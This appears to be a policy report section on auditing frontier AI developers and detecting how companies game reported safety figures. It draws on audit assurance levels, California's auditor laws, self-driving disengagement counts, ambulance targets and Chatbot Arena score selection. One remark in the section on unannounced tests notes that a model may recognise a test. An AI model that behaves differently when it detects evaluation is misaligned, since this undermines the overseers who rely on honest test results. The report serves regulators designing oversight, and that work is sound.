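### What an audit can establish

Independent auditors could do much of this work. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that transparency alone can't justify trust in frontier developers, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want auditors to interview staff and see private information, including training processes, compute allocation and governance records. Auditors would also choose their own measures where necessary, instead of only confirming the company's.

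Audits differ in how much they can establish, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels.

- Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe a particular system. They recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI.
- Level 2 gives the auditor more private information, relies less on the company's statements and covers risks across the whole company. It is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
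- Level 3 would have the auditor take still less on trust.
- Level 4 would let the auditor rule out any significant deception by the company.

Level 3 and 4 audits are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. To verify a figure such as the share of code changes reviewed by an expert, a level 1 auditor might check the arithmetic in a spreadsheet supplied by the company. A level 2 auditor might compare the spreadsheet with the original logs and ask engineers how they carry out reviews. Neither could be sure that the company had not kept some changes out of the logs. A regulator should therefore publish each audit's level with its result, so that readers don't mistake a level 1 audit for proof that the company was honest.

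Audits can also go out of date within days or weeks, because developers constantly change their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and that the conclusion expire when those assumptions no longer hold. A change in the monitoring software, for example, should be enough to trigger a new check of a quarterly incident count.

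Several of the report's many contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems or promote auditing and could benefit if audits became compulsory. The claim that the top two levels are out of reach is more persuasive because it goes against that interest by limiting what auditors can offer.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

California has several times considered requiring AI audits. An early version of SB 53 would have required annual audits, according to *SB 813* (2026), a July legislative analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Business groups had objected that the auditing profession was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standards. In response, the two laws that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026 regulate auditors first.

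California's AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, auditors must register before auditing the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work and must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary tier of "independent verification organizations", which must show expertise in assessing AI risks. An order from the governor brought the deadlines forward, so the state must publish its criteria for these organizations by 1 May 2027 and complete the main work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

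Neither law requires developers to be audited, whereas Illinois will from 2028. Under SB 813, each organisation also proposes its own metrics and methods, so two approved organisations could calculate the same safety figure differently unless the state defines it.

The company being audited usually still chooses and pays the auditor. SB 813, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets a verification organisation accept market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. But an auditor who reports problems may not get next year's contract. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs, CalMatters reports.

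Auditors may also hope for a job at the company they audit. An early draft of AB 1405 barred them from working there for 12 months after the audit. The summary of the final law in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit.

The November panel suggested that California consider having state officials assign auditors to companies, and recommended licences that the state could revoke. Anthropic has proposed government or pooled funding, so that evaluators don't depend financially on any one developer.

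*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment with pollution audits at industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Normally, plants chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were often higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the experiment assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

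The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how well assigning auditors would work alone. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also easier than auditing an AI company. California may have only a handful of qualified auditors to assign, and many of them will already have worked for the companies they would audit.

### California's disengagement reports

Even if nobody lies, a company can improve a required figure without improving safety. It can reclassify events, look less hard for them, train its models to do well on the test, or choose which results to report. California's reports on self-driving cars show how much the classification of events can matter.

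From September 2014, the DMV required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report "disengagements" every year. A disengagement occurred when the self-driving system switched off because it detected a failure, or when the test driver had to take over for safety. Companies also reported the miles they drove, so anyone could calculate disengagements per mile.

It was hard to decide when safety required the driver to take over. Google's first report listed 341 disengagements in about 424,000 miles. Google explained that its cars left self-driving mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons that it did not have to report. For some of the remaining cases, engineers used a simulator to work out what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. A company that counted every takeover would have looked far worse with the same cars.

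Apple's figures for 2018 show how much a reported rate can depend on what is counted. Apple reported a disengagement about every 1.1 miles. But it also told the DMV that in the middle of the year it had begun to count only "important" disengagements, those that might have led to a safety problem or a traffic violation. On that basis it had 28 in 56,135 miles, or about one every 2,000 miles. Its cars could not have become almost 2,000 times safer within a few months, so most of the difference must have come from the new definition. Apple openly disclosed the change, and the narrower definition was arguably closer to what the DMV wanted.

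Companies also chose where to drive. A mile on a quiet suburban road counted the same as a mile in central San Francisco, and tests in other states did not count. Tesla reported few or no self-driving miles in most years because it classified the system in its customers' cars as driver assistance, which the rule did not cover.

Newspapers ranked the companies by these figures anyway. For 2019, they put the Chinese company Baidu, with one disengagement every 18,050 miles, ahead of Google's sister company Waymo, with one every 13,219. But Baidu's rate was based on only six events in 108,300 miles. With so few events, its true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from one every 8,300 miles to one every 49,000. The figures therefore could not show which company did better, even if both had counted disengagements in the same way and driven on the same roads.

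Companies with good figures also criticised the measure. Kyle Vogt, a founder of Cruise, wrote in *The Disengagement Myth* (2020) that the measure did not show whether a car was ready for commercial use. Counting takeovers could also encourage test drivers to wait too long before taking control, just as counting manual shutdowns could encourage nuclear plant operators to delay them.

The DMV has replaced the disengagement report. Under rules it first proposed in April 2025, companies report system failures that affect driving, vehicles immobilised on the road, and hard braking. A car's instruments can record braking and standstills, so these counts depend less on opinions about what might have happened. They can still mislead, because braking hard is sometimes the safest thing to do. The old reports were useful in one way, because the DMV published them company by company and outsiders could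 see that the figures were not comparable. An anonymous yearly total would have made this much harder to see.

### Ambulance times just under eight minutes

English ambulance services had to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. From the early 2000s, the government also gave health organisations star ratings, and managers could lose their jobs over poor ones. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that some services met the target for only about 40% of these calls in 2000, but by the end of 2003 even the worst met it for nearly 70%.

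Some of the improvement was not real. Response times should spread smoothly across the eight-minute limit, but at some services many recorded times fell just under it and very few just over it. Government inspectors found evidence that about a third of services had "corrected" times to bring them below eight minutes.

Services also differed in when they started the clock and in which calls they considered life-threatening. The share of emergency calls in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%. An AI developer could similarly record a slow response to a serious incident as a quick response to a less serious one.

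Many patients probably did get help sooner under the eight-minute ambulance target, so Bevan and Hood don't conclude that it was worthless. But the published percentage could not show how much sooner. The target also gave the service no reason to hurry once an ambulance was late, because a patient reached after eight minutes and one second counted the same as one reached after half an hour.

### Looking less hard

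Hospitals, like AI developers, can improve some of their reported figures by checking less often for problems. Doctors often find blood clots only by scanning for them. In *Evaluation of Surveillance Bias and the Validity of the Venous Thromboembolism Quality Measure* (2013), Karl Bilimoria and colleagues compared American hospitals by how often they scanned surgical patients. The hospitals that scanned least reported 5 clots per 1,000 patients, compared with 13.5 at those that scanned most.

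The study doesn't show that any hospital scanned less to improve its figures. There is also no proven case of an AI developer reducing its monitoring to improve its figures. This would be hard to prove, since a company can nearly always give another reason, such as cost or customers' privacy.

### Training for the test and choosing the result

Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the one they prefer. The votes produce a ranking that companies quote in their publicity. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, found that a few large companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they wanted. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

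Choosing the best score from many versions of a model raises the reported result even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose chance typically moves each score up or down by about 10 points. The highest of 27 scores would then be about 20 points above the true level, on average. A regulator would have the same problem if it let a company run a safety test 27 times and report one result of its choice.

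A developer may also never release the version that produced its best score. Meta's announcement of Llama 4 in April 2025 cited the score of an experimental version tuned for conversation, which ranked second on a leaderboard. The version that people could download later ranked 32nd on the same leaderboard.

Singh and colleagues also studied training for the test. The companies whose models appeared most often in the Arena received the most data about what its visitors ask and prefer. When the researchers trained a model on mixtures containing increasing amounts of Arena data, its win rate on a test of similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Part of that gain may be real, since the model got better at what visitors wanted, but the result doesn't show that it improved at anything else.

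The Arena's operators disputed parts of the study, arguing that testing several versions helps companies find the one people prefer, so the chosen version may really be better. That is a reasonable defence of private testing, but not of failing to report how many versions a company tried. A safety regulator can require developers to register each test run in advance and report every result.

### Warning signs

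A cluster of values that just meet a threshold is the easiest sign of manipulation to look for. Suppose a rule requires developers to assess serious alerts within 30 minutes. If a company records 60 assessments in the last two minutes before the limit and 20 in the two minutes after it, the difference is extremely unlikely to be due to chance. If the counts were six and two, a split at least that favourable would happen by chance about one time in seven. The check needs many cases, so it works for alerts but not for serious incidents, which are rarer. A cluster may also form because staff hurry to meet the deadline, so inspectors need to compare the recorded times with the original logs before accusing anyone.

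A regulator should also ask a company to explain any sudden improvement without a clear cause and, if the method has changed, to provide the old and new figures side by side. Baidu went from one disengagement every 206 miles in 2018 to one every 18,050 in 2019, an 88-fold improvement. Better software, easier roads or a different way of counting could each have contributed, and nobody has shown that the company did anything wrong.

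Disagreement between independent sources is usually stronger evidence. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American laboratory tests because their software detected the test and turned up the pollution controls. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on the road and found that two Volkswagens exceeded the legal limit, one by up to 35 times.

For AI incidents, reports from outsiders could be the second source. SB 53 already lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state. If a developer lists 40 incidents, outsiders report 10, and six are on both lists, the developer apparently found 60% of those that outsiders noticed. If it found the same share of all incidents, the true total is

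estimated total = developer's count × outsiders' count ÷ number on both lists = 40 × 10 ÷ 6 ≈ 67

The estimate is probably too low, because both the company and outsiders tend to notice the most conspicuous incidents. It also can't cover incidents that stay inside the company.

### Remedies and their limits

A regulator can pair each figure with another that would get worse if a company gamed the first, such as a review share with a defect rate. Pairing adds to the cost of reporting, and a determined company could manipulate both figures, but keeping two figures consistent is harder than changing one.

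Replacing a threshold with an average removes the reason to shift reported values across the threshold. In 2017, NHS England dropped its eight-minute target for ambulance responses. For the most urgent calls, services now aim for an average of seven minutes and for 90% of responses within 15 minutes. Every minute saved improves the average. Services could still manipulate times near the 15-minute threshold, and they can still start the clock late.

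Unannounced tests make it harder for a developer to prepare. A government team could attack a public model through ordinary customer accounts, so that the developer doesn't know which conversations are part of the test. The model may still recognise a test. The team would also need the developer's help to reach internal models, which would give the developer advance notice.

Permanent inspectors would reduce that problem. In September 2026, Newsom asked experts to consider placing verification organisations inside frontier companies' labs, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. But inspectors who work with a company's staff every day may adopt the staff's views, so the state would need to rotate the inspectors.

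Random audits let a small office deter many companies. If the regulator picks two of eight developers each quarter, a company that misreports for a whole year has about a 68% chance of being audited (1 − 0.75⁴). The same company may be audited twice in a row, which it will find unfair, but exempting companies after an audit would tell them when it was safe to misreport. Audits also deter only if the auditors can recognise false figures. If they catch half of the false figures they examine, the chance of exposure over the year falls to about 41%.
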